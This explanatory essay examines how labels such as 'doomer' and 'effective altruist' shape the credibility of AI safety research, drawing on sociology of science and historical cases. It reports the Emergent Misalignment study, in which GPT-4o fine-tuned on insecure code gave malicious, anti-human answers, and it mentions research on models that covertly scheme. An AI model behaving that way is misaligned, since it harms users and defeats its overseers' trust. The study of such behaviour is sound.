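# How ideological labels affect the public credibility of AI safety research

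## The labels, the research they are applied to, and what credibility means

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In common use, the term mostly refers to work on advanced systems, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents. Supporters and critics have given this research and the people who do it many other names, including "doomer", "effective altruist" and "TESCREAL". These names, and now "AI safety" itself, are umbrella labels, which group many people or views under a single name and suggest that they share an ideology.

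People who argue about AI policy often assume that such labels matter, and that a researcher called a doomer will struggle to get people to consider even a sound experiment. This is an empirical claim and may be false. Judging it requires some knowledge of what the researchers do, because most of the labels describe people's beliefs rather than their work.

### The work

Technical alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of this work resembles other experimental computer science. Researchers train models, test how they behave and try to work out what happens inside them. A columnist in Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) saw no specific evidence that machines would take over, but still wanted more money for research into models' inner workings because it might help people detect deception in a model.

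*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of this research. The researchers took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and got code with a security hole that the reply did not mention. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Models trained on secure code stayed normal. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal, almost always, if the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The malicious answers seemed to come from the apparent intent behind the code rather than from the code itself.

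A reader who sees no risk of human extinction can still check this result by repeating the fine-tuning and counting the answers, and researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect within months. It is harder to say what the result implies for much more capable systems, and an author's wider outlook may well influence their answer. The author list includes a researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group with roots in effective altruism, and another from Warsaw University of Technology, so a reader could label the paper effective altruist research if hostile to it, or computer science if friendly.

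### The names

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes an argument with many voices and ideologies and more than two sides. The vocabulary is untidy as a result. Several of the labels refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

| Label | Who uses it | Whom it covers | Do those people accept it? |
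|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Accelerationists, politicians, journalists, some AI ethics researchers | People who think AI may well cause human extinction; loosely, anyone who voices alarm about AI | Mostly no, with exceptions |
| Effective altruist | Members of the movement, journalists, political opponents | Members; in hostile use, also people who took the movement's money or worked beside its members | Members usually do; many of the others do not |
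| Longtermist | Philosophers, effective altruists, their critics | People who treat improving the long-term future as a key moral priority | Usually, as the name of a moral view |
| Rationalist | Members and outsiders | The community around the web forum LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning and has worried about AI since the 2000s | Generally yes |
| TESCREAL | The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and critics who follow them | Adherents of seven ideologies, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism among them, that Gebru and Torres say drive the pursuit of AGI | Rarely |
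| AI safety | Researchers, companies, governments | People who work to prevent serious harm from AI, though speakers differ on which harms count | Yes; it is their own name for the field |
| Woke AI | American conservatives, including the Trump administration | Chatbots that they think lean left, and the companies and researchers they hold responsible | No |
| Accelerationist (e/acc, for "effective accelerationism") | Supporters and opponents | People who want companies to build advanced AI as fast as possible | Yes; supporters coined "e/acc" |
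| Decel (for "decelerationist") | Accelerationists, mostly online | Anyone who wants AI development to go slower or under tighter rules | Rarely |

The names people choose for themselves also cause trouble. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" once meant practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity," which everyone supports but people define differently.

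AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety, with its own conferences and authors. Its researchers study harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. Outsiders often confuse the two fields, but some AI ethics researchers are among the sharpest critics of AI safety. A politician who attacks "woke AI" and "doomers" in one speech may therefore be grouping together people who have criticised each other for years.

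Much of the abuse comes from accelerationists. Salon (2024) reports that some of them consider slowing AI down to be murder, because AI would have saved lives. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that "doomer" mainly marks the speaker as a member of the e/acc camp and the person being described as an enemy. That may once have been a fair description, but it does not fit Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), who use the word even though they despise accelerationism. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, they call doomers and boosters two faces of one coin because, in their view, both groups believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

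People who worry about AI risk also have a label for their opponents. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) applies the term "deniers", familiar from climate politics, to people who dismiss the danger.

### Where "doomer" came from

The word *doomer* is older than the argument about AI. Merriam-Webster's entry lists two earlier senses, a judge who pronounces sentence and a prophet of bad outcomes, and quotes the playwright Robert Greene using the word in the late sixteenth century. The modern sense developed among people who worried about "peak oil", the idea that oil production would soon decline and take the economy with it. The etymologist Barry Popik found the word only rarely before 23 February 2005, when a member of a peak oil internet forum invited others to sort the forum's best-known writers into optimists, moderates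 and doomers. Doomers were those who thought it was all over for the human race.

Within five weeks, another member objected to a colleague calling himself a doomer, arguing that nobody who believed all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts about the problem. By August someone was writing about being a "happy doomer". In 2011 a contributor listed the names in circulation, with doomers and alarmists at one end and deniers and cornucopians at the other. Nearly all the ways people used such labels in the later dispute over AI had already appeared in these exchanges.

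The word "doomer" spread from discussions of oil to climate change, and around 2018 to a cartoon of a despairing young man on the message board 4chan. AI researchers and rationalists had also been using "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, but "doomer" came later to discussions of AI. Semafor's guide appeared in March 2023, days after an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It mentioned "killer robots" and quoted the journalist Casey Newton on "alarmists", but did not use "doomer". In the same season, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* mocked the campaigner Tristan Harris, best known as a critic of social media, for asserting AI's "godlike powers" without evidence. By September 2025 the word had reached public radio, where Kaste (2025), introducing an NPR report, went from "AI researchers"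 to "AI Doomers" to researchers into AI safety within a few sentences, as though the three were much the same people.

They are not, or at least the word runs together beliefs that differ a great deal. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, from a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, separates three:

- Extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers hold this view, and so do heads of the leading AI companies, several of whom signed a public statement to that effect in 2023.
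- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, believe this.
- Extinction is inevitable and there is no point in trying to stop it. Few people in the AI debate think so.

Merriam-Webster's definition, which comes closest to the fatalist view, describes someone so pessimistic that they often see efforts to solve the problem as futile. A reader who knows the word from the dictionary or from climate politics will therefore assume that an alignment researcher labeled with it holds a belief that would make alignment research pointless. The peak-oil forum had noted the same contradiction in 2005.

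Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed replacing the word with a scale. It calls people who put the probability of doom below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those between about 2% and 20% "AGI-wary", those up to about 80% "AGI-alarmed" and the rest "AGI-grim". He offered separate terms for what people want done, since someone who puts the probability at 10% may favour a ban, while someone who puts it at 50% may work at an AI company hoping to steer it. The names are precise and unlikely to be used as insults, but none of them caught on, as AISafety.info concedes.

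Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer. Borretti (2026), a blogger who writes software, calls himself one in the title of his essay, *The Education of a Doomer*. The two accounts are compatible, since Borretti was not a subject of Kaplan's fieldwork. Much of Borretti's essay concerns what happens to ordinary people's political power once their labour has no value, which again broadens the term well beyond fear of extinction.

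### Effective altruism and the field's money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. It first became prominent in Oxford and the Bay Area in the late 2000s and spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

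AI became a concern within effective altruism (EA) largely through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Suppose ten billion people will live in the future if humanity survives, which is a low guess. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves ten thousand lives in expectation, which few charities can match. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But for someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years, concern for people alive today is reason enough to work on AI safety, so a person can do this work without being a longtermist or having any interest in EA.

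But the institutional ties are real, and the most visible are financial. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017 and has funded alignment and safety research for years. A Semafor columnist counted Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 as part of the same funding and complained that a small, rich subculture was dominating the conversation. The money also reaches people who explain the field. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the journalism centre where he works.

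Some people in rationalist circles helped to start the AI race. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, by Ben Landau-Taylor, traces DeepMind's early funding to those circles. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Readers on LessWrong disputed much of the essay. One objected to the idea of a single doomer movement, and another asked why an essay about the field's strategy said so little about AI safety research, a fair question that also applies to much other writing about doomers.

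AI safety has drawn people as well as money from effective altruism (EA). University EA groups and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of the movement, have steered students toward AI safety jobs. Scribner cites Time's reporting of deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run it, has identified as an effective altruist.

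Alignment researchers have long posted results and half-finished ideas on LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where a technical note may appear beside a debate on moral philosophy. Other ideas were never posted. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on in-person interviews with 17 specialists because many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime talk at AI labs and shared offices. An outsider who wanted to follow the work therefore had to spend time around the movement.

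So the label "effective altruist" describes the research less accurately than its hostile users suggest, but the connection is real. Events that affect the movement's reputation can therefore also affect the research's. These include the fraud conviction of the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the attacks by Trump administration officials in September 2026.

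### Belief and standing

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source's factual claims. Legitimacy is how far an audience accepts that a group is entitled to speak, be funded and be consulted on a subject. A group can have one without the other. A senator might accept every number in the insecure-code study and still think that people funded by EA money should not help write the law. A senator might also invite a safety researcher to testify for the sake of balance, without believing any of the testimony.

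Critics of AI safety often challenge its legitimacy. Rumman Chowdhury, who has long worked on AI ethics, has pointed out that the people most worried about extinction tend to be white, male and wealthy. If she is right, that is a reason to doubt that they should set everyone's priorities, but it does not make any particular measurement wrong. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget that most safety advocates are sincere but that their story is self-serving, because it directs philanthropic money to work they already wanted to do. His complaint is closer to a challenge to credibility, since listeners who suspect a motive may start to doubt the facts as well.

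The audience matters as much as the label. Members of the public mostly encounter this research through news reports, and they learn little from a label they have never heard. Policymakers and their staff are more likely to know which camp a label refers to and to have their own reasons to care. Other scientists can read the methods section, but they first have to decide that the paper is worth opening. "Effective altruist" might mean nothing to a voter, a lot to a congressional aide, and something else to a peer reviewer.

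A label can serve as what persuasion researchers call a source cue, which is information about the speaker that people use to judge a message without examining the message itself. Everyday observation can't show how much a label reduces credibility, because people whom others call doomers tend to make startling claims, and an audience that disbelieves them may be reacting to the claim rather than the label. Measuring the label's effect requires keeping the claim fixed while changing the label. Suppose one group of readers gets a summary of the insecure-code study that attributes it to "computer scientists", and a second group, picked at random from the same population, gets the identical summary attributed to "effective altruists" or "AI doomers". Both groups rate how likely the result is to be true and, separately, say whether the researchers should advise the government. Comparing their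 answers would test whether readers believe the same finding less when the researchers carry the label.

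## Theories of how a label could change what people believe

People might believe a finding less once its authors carry an ideological label, according to theories from sociologists who study groups that compete for authority and psychologists who study how listeners decide whom to trust. Some of these theories describe losses of credibility that an experiment comparing two groups of readers would not detect.

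### Boundary-work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked how people separate science from non-science in practice, for instance when a government agency funds physicists but not psychics. Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates the two, such as Karl Popper's view that evidence could, in principle, refute a scientific theory. Gieryn used "boundary-work" for what scientists do when they attribute selected characteristics to science, or to its methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity as non-science. Science has many characteristics, some of which conflict, so a speaker can choose the ones that suit the occasion.

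His first example was John Tyndall, a physicist who ran the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public support at a time when British scientists had few jobs or laboratories. The churches were an obstacle because they had a hold on education and claimed authority over natural events. The government still called for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen pointed to the prayers. Tyndall encouraged a test in which the nation would pray for one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. Engineers were another obstacle, since many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had driven the Industrial Revolution without help from science.

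Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the churches, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against the engineers. Both descriptions served to extend scientists' authority into areas that others controlled. He did not always succeed, and in 1882, after sixteen years advising the Board of Trade on lighthouses, he resigned in protest at losing the argument to the engineers. But by 1914, two decades after his death, civil research was receiving £2 million of public money. Gieryn thinks arguments like Tyndall's helped, and they may have, though an industrial state had many other reasons to start funding science.

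The Edinburgh dispute over phrenology is closer to the case of AI safety, because both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that an expert could judge a person's character by feeling the bumps on the skull. Edinburgh's anatomists and their allies complained that religious and political aims had corrupted the judgement of George Combe, the leading local phrenologist. They also said his theories were too vague to test and that he appealed to the public instead of to experts. Combe believed, for example, that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

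Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later took up some phrenological ideas without admitting the phrenologists to their field. Gieryn's second use of boundary-work is this kind of expulsion. A group keeps authority and jobs to itself by defining rivals as outsiders, often with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". But because phrenology was also mostly wrong, the case cannot show how much of Combe's defeat came from his opponents' descriptions of him and how much from evidence like Hamilton's.

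American scientists used boundary-work to protect their autonomy in 1982. The Reagan administration feared that open research was helping the Soviet military, and in August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded in September. It argued that university research accounted for very little of the leakage, blamed espionage and equipment sales instead, and asked the government to leave basic science alone. Yet it also argued that America's technological lead rested on basic science, and hinted that Washington should pay more for it. The panel thus played down the connection between basic science and weapons when it argued against secrecy, but emphasized it when it discussed funding. The outcome was still undecided when Gieryn wrote about the dispute.

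Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, and both theoretical and empirical, so each speaker could pick a true description that also helped their case.

### From insult to exclusion

Gieryn later turned to how people decide whom to believe. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), he argued that science gets much of its authority after claims leave the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use rough mental maps of what is science and what is ideology, faith or nonsense. He described disputes over these maps as credibility contests. In a 2008 chapter, *Cultural Boundaries*, he noted that judges, journalists and ordinary people do boundary-work too. That makes the idea easier to apply to AI, where many of the people who use the labels have never done research.

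Lamont and Molnár (2002), in *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences*, distinguish symbolic boundaries, which are the distinctions people use to categorize others, from social boundaries, which are lasting differences in who gets resources and opportunities, such as jobs. A symbolic boundary can become a social one only when people widely agree on it, and even then it may not.

A columnist who calls a researcher a doomer draws a symbolic boundary. If universities stop hiring people labeled this way, or committees stop inviting them to testify, it becomes a social boundary. A symbolic boundary can last for years without becoming a social one. The *Edinburgh Review* called phrenology "trash" in 1803, but the leading phrenologists kept their popular reputation as scientists until at least 1820. A count of hostile articles about AI safety is therefore weak evidence of whether its researchers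 have lost jobs, invitations or reputation.

People inside a field also draw boundaries. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining the field simply as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but in practice people often treat some of the topics it covers as marginal. The paper argues that this treatment affects which research gets priority and whose concerns institutions hear. Boundary-work also occurs between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes their separate intellectual traditions.

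The value of belonging to a field can also change. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, describe Grodal's study of nanotechnology. The field's early members first widened its definition, and university scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers then claimed the name because it brought money and attention. When the early members began to feel that their identity and resources were threatened, they narrowed the definition again, and some newcomers moved to other fields. If the name "AI safety" became a disadvantage, researchers at the edge of the field would probably drop it first, perhaps without changing their experiments.

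### Boundary-work over AI safety

All three of Gieryn's uses appear in recent statements about AI safety. When the second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it was meant to give decision-makers "the rigorous evidence needed to steer AI" toward a safe and beneficial future, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This was an attempt at expansion, because Bengio was claiming a place for scientific evidence in the decisions governments and companies make about the direction of AI.

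The same project also protects its autonomy. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) stresses that the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the next step was up to policymakers, and he gave some of his views as a researcher rather than as chair. Like the Academy's panel in 1982, he separated evidence from decisions. Also like the panel, he needed to draw the line between them in slightly different places for different purposes, because the evidence had to be close enough to policy to guide it but far enough away to stay neutral. A critic who calls the experts ideologues is attacking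 that separation, whatever the critic thinks of the evidence.

An example of expulsion is the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2026 essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle presents it as an explanation of the difference between "AI safety" and "AI doom". A reader who accepts the distinction can respect AI safety while dismissing AI doom. However, some work is hard to place on either side. The insecure-code experiment tested an existing model, but its result also matters to people who fear what later models might do.

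Critics can also expel safety researchers by saying that they lack the right skills. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records a common argument that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so are not qualified to judge the risk. It replies that nobody has to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic caused by a biological weapon. Hamilton similarly asked Combe for a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology.

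Critics also say that AI safety "isn't scientific". In *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) says this can mean either that nobody can currently test the field's claims or that the claims break a basic rule of science, as a perpetual motion machine would. Masley accepts the first charge for the question of whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and adds that it applies equally to economics and nuclear deterrence theory. He rejects the second. A speaker who switches between the two meanings can make a forecast that is only hard to test sound like homeopathy. Neither charge applies to an experiment that anyone with access to the model can repeat.

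### Psychological routes from a label to disbelief

Boundary-work describes what speakers are trying to do, but not why listeners would go along with them. Psychology suggests several reasons.

One theory is that a label acts as a source cue, which readers use instead of checking a study. If so, labels should matter less to readers who have the time and training to check the study themselves.

A label could also change what people believe through partisan identity. According to social identity theory, which Lamont and Molnár summarise, people want to think well of their own group and so look for ways it is better than others. Once a party's leaders have attached a label to some researchers, the party's supporters can feel disloyal for believing them, even if they can follow the methods. Supporters of the other party may believe the researchers more for the same reason. *AI Research Considerations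 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that existential safety could become tied to political ideologies in this way, as climate change had.

A label can also spread to people it does not describe. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for the discredit that relatives and friends come to share, in part, with a stigmatised person. An academic who has no interest in EA but takes a grant from an EA-linked funder could be in a similar position. Colleagues might accept all her results but prefer not to write a paper with her, in which case she would keep her credibility but lose some legitimacy.

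Finally, researchers who fear a label may keep quiet. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the general pattern a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is unpopular stop voicing it and so make it look even rarer. Something like this may have affected AI safety early on. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that the field developed outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical of it. If researchers who fear the label kept quiet, the public would tend to hear from those with the strongest views or the least to lose, and the label would seem to fit the field better than it does.

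Each route should leave different traces.

| Route | What researchers should find if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source cue | People who know the label rate the same finding as less likely to be true when its authors carry it, and the difference shrinks when they can check the methods | People who know the label well give the same ratings with and without it |
| Partisan identity | The label lowers belief among one party's supporters but not the other's, and the gap grows after party leaders use it | Belief falls by the same amount in both parties |
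| Stigma by association | People with ties to a labelled group lose invitations, co-authors or grants, even when colleagues accept their results | Such ties make no difference among researchers whose work is equally good |
| Silence | Researchers express more concern anonymously than under their own names | Their anonymous and public opinions match |

Survey experiments on the public can test for source cues and partisan identity. They would almost entirely miss the other two routes, because stigma by association works through colleagues and institutions, and silence keeps the message from reaching the public. Averaging results across parties could also obscure the effect of partisan identity. If a label lowered belief by ten points in one party and raised it by ten in an equally large one, the overall effect would be zero.

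### When a label is fair evidence

People sometimes have good reason to discount a labelled source. If a laboratory reports danger almost every time it tests a model, its latest warning should count for less than one from a laboratory that seldom reports danger. Readers can use probability theory to calculate how much less.

Suppose 600 of 2,000 AI models are dangerous, so the probability that any given model is dangerous is 0.3 before testing. A neutral laboratory reports danger in 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It therefore issues 540 correct warnings and 140 false ones. Since 540 of the 680 warnings are correct, a reader who sees one should raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.3 to 0.79.

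A source that the reader thinks is ideological might report danger in 95% of dangerous models but also in 60% of safe ones, which would make 570 correct warnings and 840 false alarms. After a warning from this source, belief that the model is dangerous should rise only to 0.40 (570 out of 1,410). The ideological source misses fewer dangerous models than the neutral laboratory does, but its warnings carry less weight because so many of them are about safe models.

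Suppose the neutral laboratory then tests the models that the ideological source warned about. It confirms the warning for 513 of the 570 dangerous models and wrongly confirms it for 84 of the 840 safe ones. A reader who hears both warnings about a model should put the probability that it is dangerous at 0.86 (513 out of 597). The neutral laboratory's warning alone would have justified 0.79, so the discounted warning still adds some evidence.

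Discounting a source's warnings is rational when the reader has reason to think its false-alarm rate is high. Earlier false warnings or a habit of publishing only alarming results would be good reasons. A label chosen by the source's opponents is much weaker evidence. If the labelled source is as careful as the neutral laboratory, a reader who trusts the label will raise their belief to only 0.40 when they should raise it to 0.79.

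A reader can often learn more from the methods than from the label. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they want more rigour precisely because they take the risks seriously. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers grew attached to the animals, relied on striking anecdotes and seldom used controls. Good controls make false alarms less likely, whatever the researchers believe.

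The ape research ended when one of its own enthusiasts, Herbert Terrace, changed his mind. He had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funders withdrew after he published. A result like his, which goes against the researcher's own leanings, should carry a lot of weight. Of the 590 models that the ideological source would clear, only 30 are dangerous, so its all-clear should lower a reader's belief that a model is dangerous from 0.3 to about 0.05, roughly the same figure as after an all-clear from the neutral laboratory. A reader who ignores all labelled sources will therefore miss good evidence when a safety researcher known for alarm reports that a model is safe.

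The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. Even if a source warned about all 2,000 models, its warnings would only leave a reader's belief at the starting value of 0.3. Belief should fall below that only if the source is more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one, which is a much stranger accusation than bias. A reader also commits the fallacy by still dismissing a result after independent laboratories have confirmed it, because of who found it first.

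People in the AI safety debate often wrongly treat a motive for making a claim as proof that the claim is false. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes critics who trace the funding of AI safety groups and conclude that the concerns have no basis in reality. He grants that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, then presents signs that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the criticism for reasons of their own. Industry backing is likewise a reason to check what the critics say, but it does not refute them. The subtitle of *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, calls AI's destruction of humanity a story imposed by the AI industry itself. Even if the story did come from the industry, showing that it is false takes a separate argument.

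A better way to deal with a suspected motive is to check whether people without it hold the same view. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) does this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, where he answers the charge that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. He adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, so a wish to sell AI cannot explain why they started giving them.

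This is good evidence against the corporate motive, but weaker evidence about the risk. The researchers in the survey gave opinions, and many had probably read the same arguments, so their answers are not 1,580 separate tests. Whether a replication counts as independent also depends on the bias a reader suspects. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the insecure-code result, which gives some reassurance to readers worried about effective altruist ideology. Readers who think AI companies exaggerate the power of their products would want a university to replicate it.

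### An objection to boundary-work theory

Gieryn's theory can't be used to decide who is right, which may frustrate a reader who wants to know whether to believe AI safety research. In a 2008 chapter, he discusses a 2005 Pennsylvania trial over whether a school district could teach intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer, in science classes. The lawyer for the parents who objected described science as data, laboratory work and testable hypotheses. The school board's lawyer described it as openness to new ideas and a refusal to bow to the dominant theory. The judge ruled that intelligent design was religion. Gieryn, however, analysed both lawyers' speeches in the same way, as attempts to put their own side inside the boundary of science, and wrote that it was emphatically not the job of sociologists to decide which was correct.

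Gieryn's neutrality makes his theory useful for studying labels, but the theory is not a guide to what is true, and he did not offer it as one. People have called both good and bad research unscientific, so the charge alone does not show whether the research is sound. Showing that a label is unfair does not settle the question either. That requires examining the evidence, as Hamilton did with the cerebellum and Terrace did with his tapes.

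The objection is a bigger problem for the theory's account of who wins. If the anatomists beat Combe partly because they were right, a history of boundary-work will tend to overstate what their rhetoric achieved, and the same would be true of a history of the label "doomer". *AI Risk Skepticism* proposes one way to judge the evidence apart from the rhetoric, which is to have impartial juries of scientists from outside the field meet only to evaluate the evidence for a particular claim. The jurors would still have read the news, so it would help to remove the authors' names from the papers first.

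## Historical cases: labels for scientists who warned of catastrophe

Between 1972 and 1986, scientists and engineers published warnings about three catastrophes that had never happened: the collapse of an overgrown world economy, a dark winter after a nuclear war, and microscopic machines that copy themselves out of control. Critics called them doom-mongers and disarmament campaigners, and accused them of frightening children. Each warning also met serious technical criticism, so we can ask, at least roughly, whether the label or the criticism did more harm.

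### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* came out in March 1972. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, a loose circle of businessmen, scientists and officials. Using a computer model, they argued that if population, industry, pollution, food production and the use of resources kept growing as they were, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and only a deliberate halt could prevent a collapse. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012).

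The model, World3, covers the years 1900 to 2100 with about 150 equations. Some of them simply add and subtract, such as adding births to the population and subtracting deaths. Most of the others describe influences, such as the effect of pollution on life expectancy, and rely on estimates. Growth comes from two loops, in which more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for building factories. But farmland and minerals are finite, and the effects of shortages are delayed, so the simulated economy grows past what the planet can support. In the best known of the book's 12 scenarios, the "standard run", industry exhausts its resources by the middle of this century, farms lose the supplies they get from industry, and deaths rise. When the team doubled the starting stock of resources, industry grew further and pollution caused the collapse instead.

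The "doom" label was in use before *Limits* appeared. In February 1972 the British weekly The Spectator (1972) described John Maddox, the editor of the journal Nature, as someone who reacted sharply to cries of "Doom". Eight days after *Limits* came out, Nature ran a piece headed "Another Whiff of Doomsday", and Maddox's own book, *The Doomsday Syndrome*, followed the same year. Its main targets were the biologists Paul Ehrlich and Barry Commoner, whom Maddox accused of projecting current trends indefinitely into the future, according to Law & Liberty's *Paul Ehrlich's False Gospel*. But he treated "doomsday literature" as a genre. In *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, Maddox (1972) placed in that genre a book by the physicist Dennis Gabor, a member of the Club of Rome, while admitting that Gabor was more erudite than most and considered himself an optimist. By December the American press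 had picked up the theme, with Science News' *The Men Who Cry Doomsday* (1972).

The most careful criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. The group's book appeared in Britain as *Thinking About the Future*. Universe Books, the New York publisher that had also published *Limits*, released it in the United States as *Models of doom* (Cole et al., 1973). The word "doom" in the American title may therefore reflect what the publisher thought would sell more than the group's opinion of the MIT team.

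The Sussex group's main complaint was that a computer lent false authority to guesses. They pointed out that every model depends on its assumptions, and that the MIT team had left steady technical progress out of several parts of World3. When the Sussex group added it, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. They also argued that poor people would never get a fair share without growth. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried, 2011), a history of the book's reception in Britain and West Germany, describes similar objections from economists. Wilfred Beckerman, who called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", thought it overlooked how prices rise when something becomes scarce, which encourages people to find substitutes. Critics on the German left instead attacked the motive, saying that the Club of Rome's businessmen could afford to question growth.

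Christopher Freeman of the Sussex group used the label "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who predicted in 1798 that population would outrun food. The label was a taunt, but it also conveyed the technical objection, since Malthus's mistake was to underestimate technology.

West German politicians took the debate over *Limits* seriously, which does not fit its supporters' tendency to blame hostile reviewers for the book's neglect. An article on the website Resilience, for example, quotes Newsweek's verdict, "a piece of irresponsible nonsense", and says that policymakers were happy to be relieved of the book and have ignored it since. In West Germany, Chancellor Willy Brandt spoke of the damage done by growth that people measured only in quantity, and his Social Democrats put "quality of life" into the title of their 1972 manifesto. The Christian Democrats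 began to qualify their own enthusiasm for growth. Seefried counts the debate among the factors that led to the founding of the Green party. The book had less influence in Britain, where the technical criticism was stronger, but the Labour Party was also preoccupied with strikes and unemployment. In both countries the oil crisis of 1973 at first seemed to prove the book right, but during the recession that followed, zero growth began to look like a policy that would put people out of work.

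The authors' careers survived. They published updated editions in 1992 and 2004 and kept to their conclusions, and Donella Meadows, the lead author, won a MacArthur fellowship in 1994. But their wider field, futures research, had depended on the belief that governments could plan and steer whole societies, and it went into crisis as that belief faded in the 1970s. According to Seefried, the argument over *Limits* hastened the crisis.

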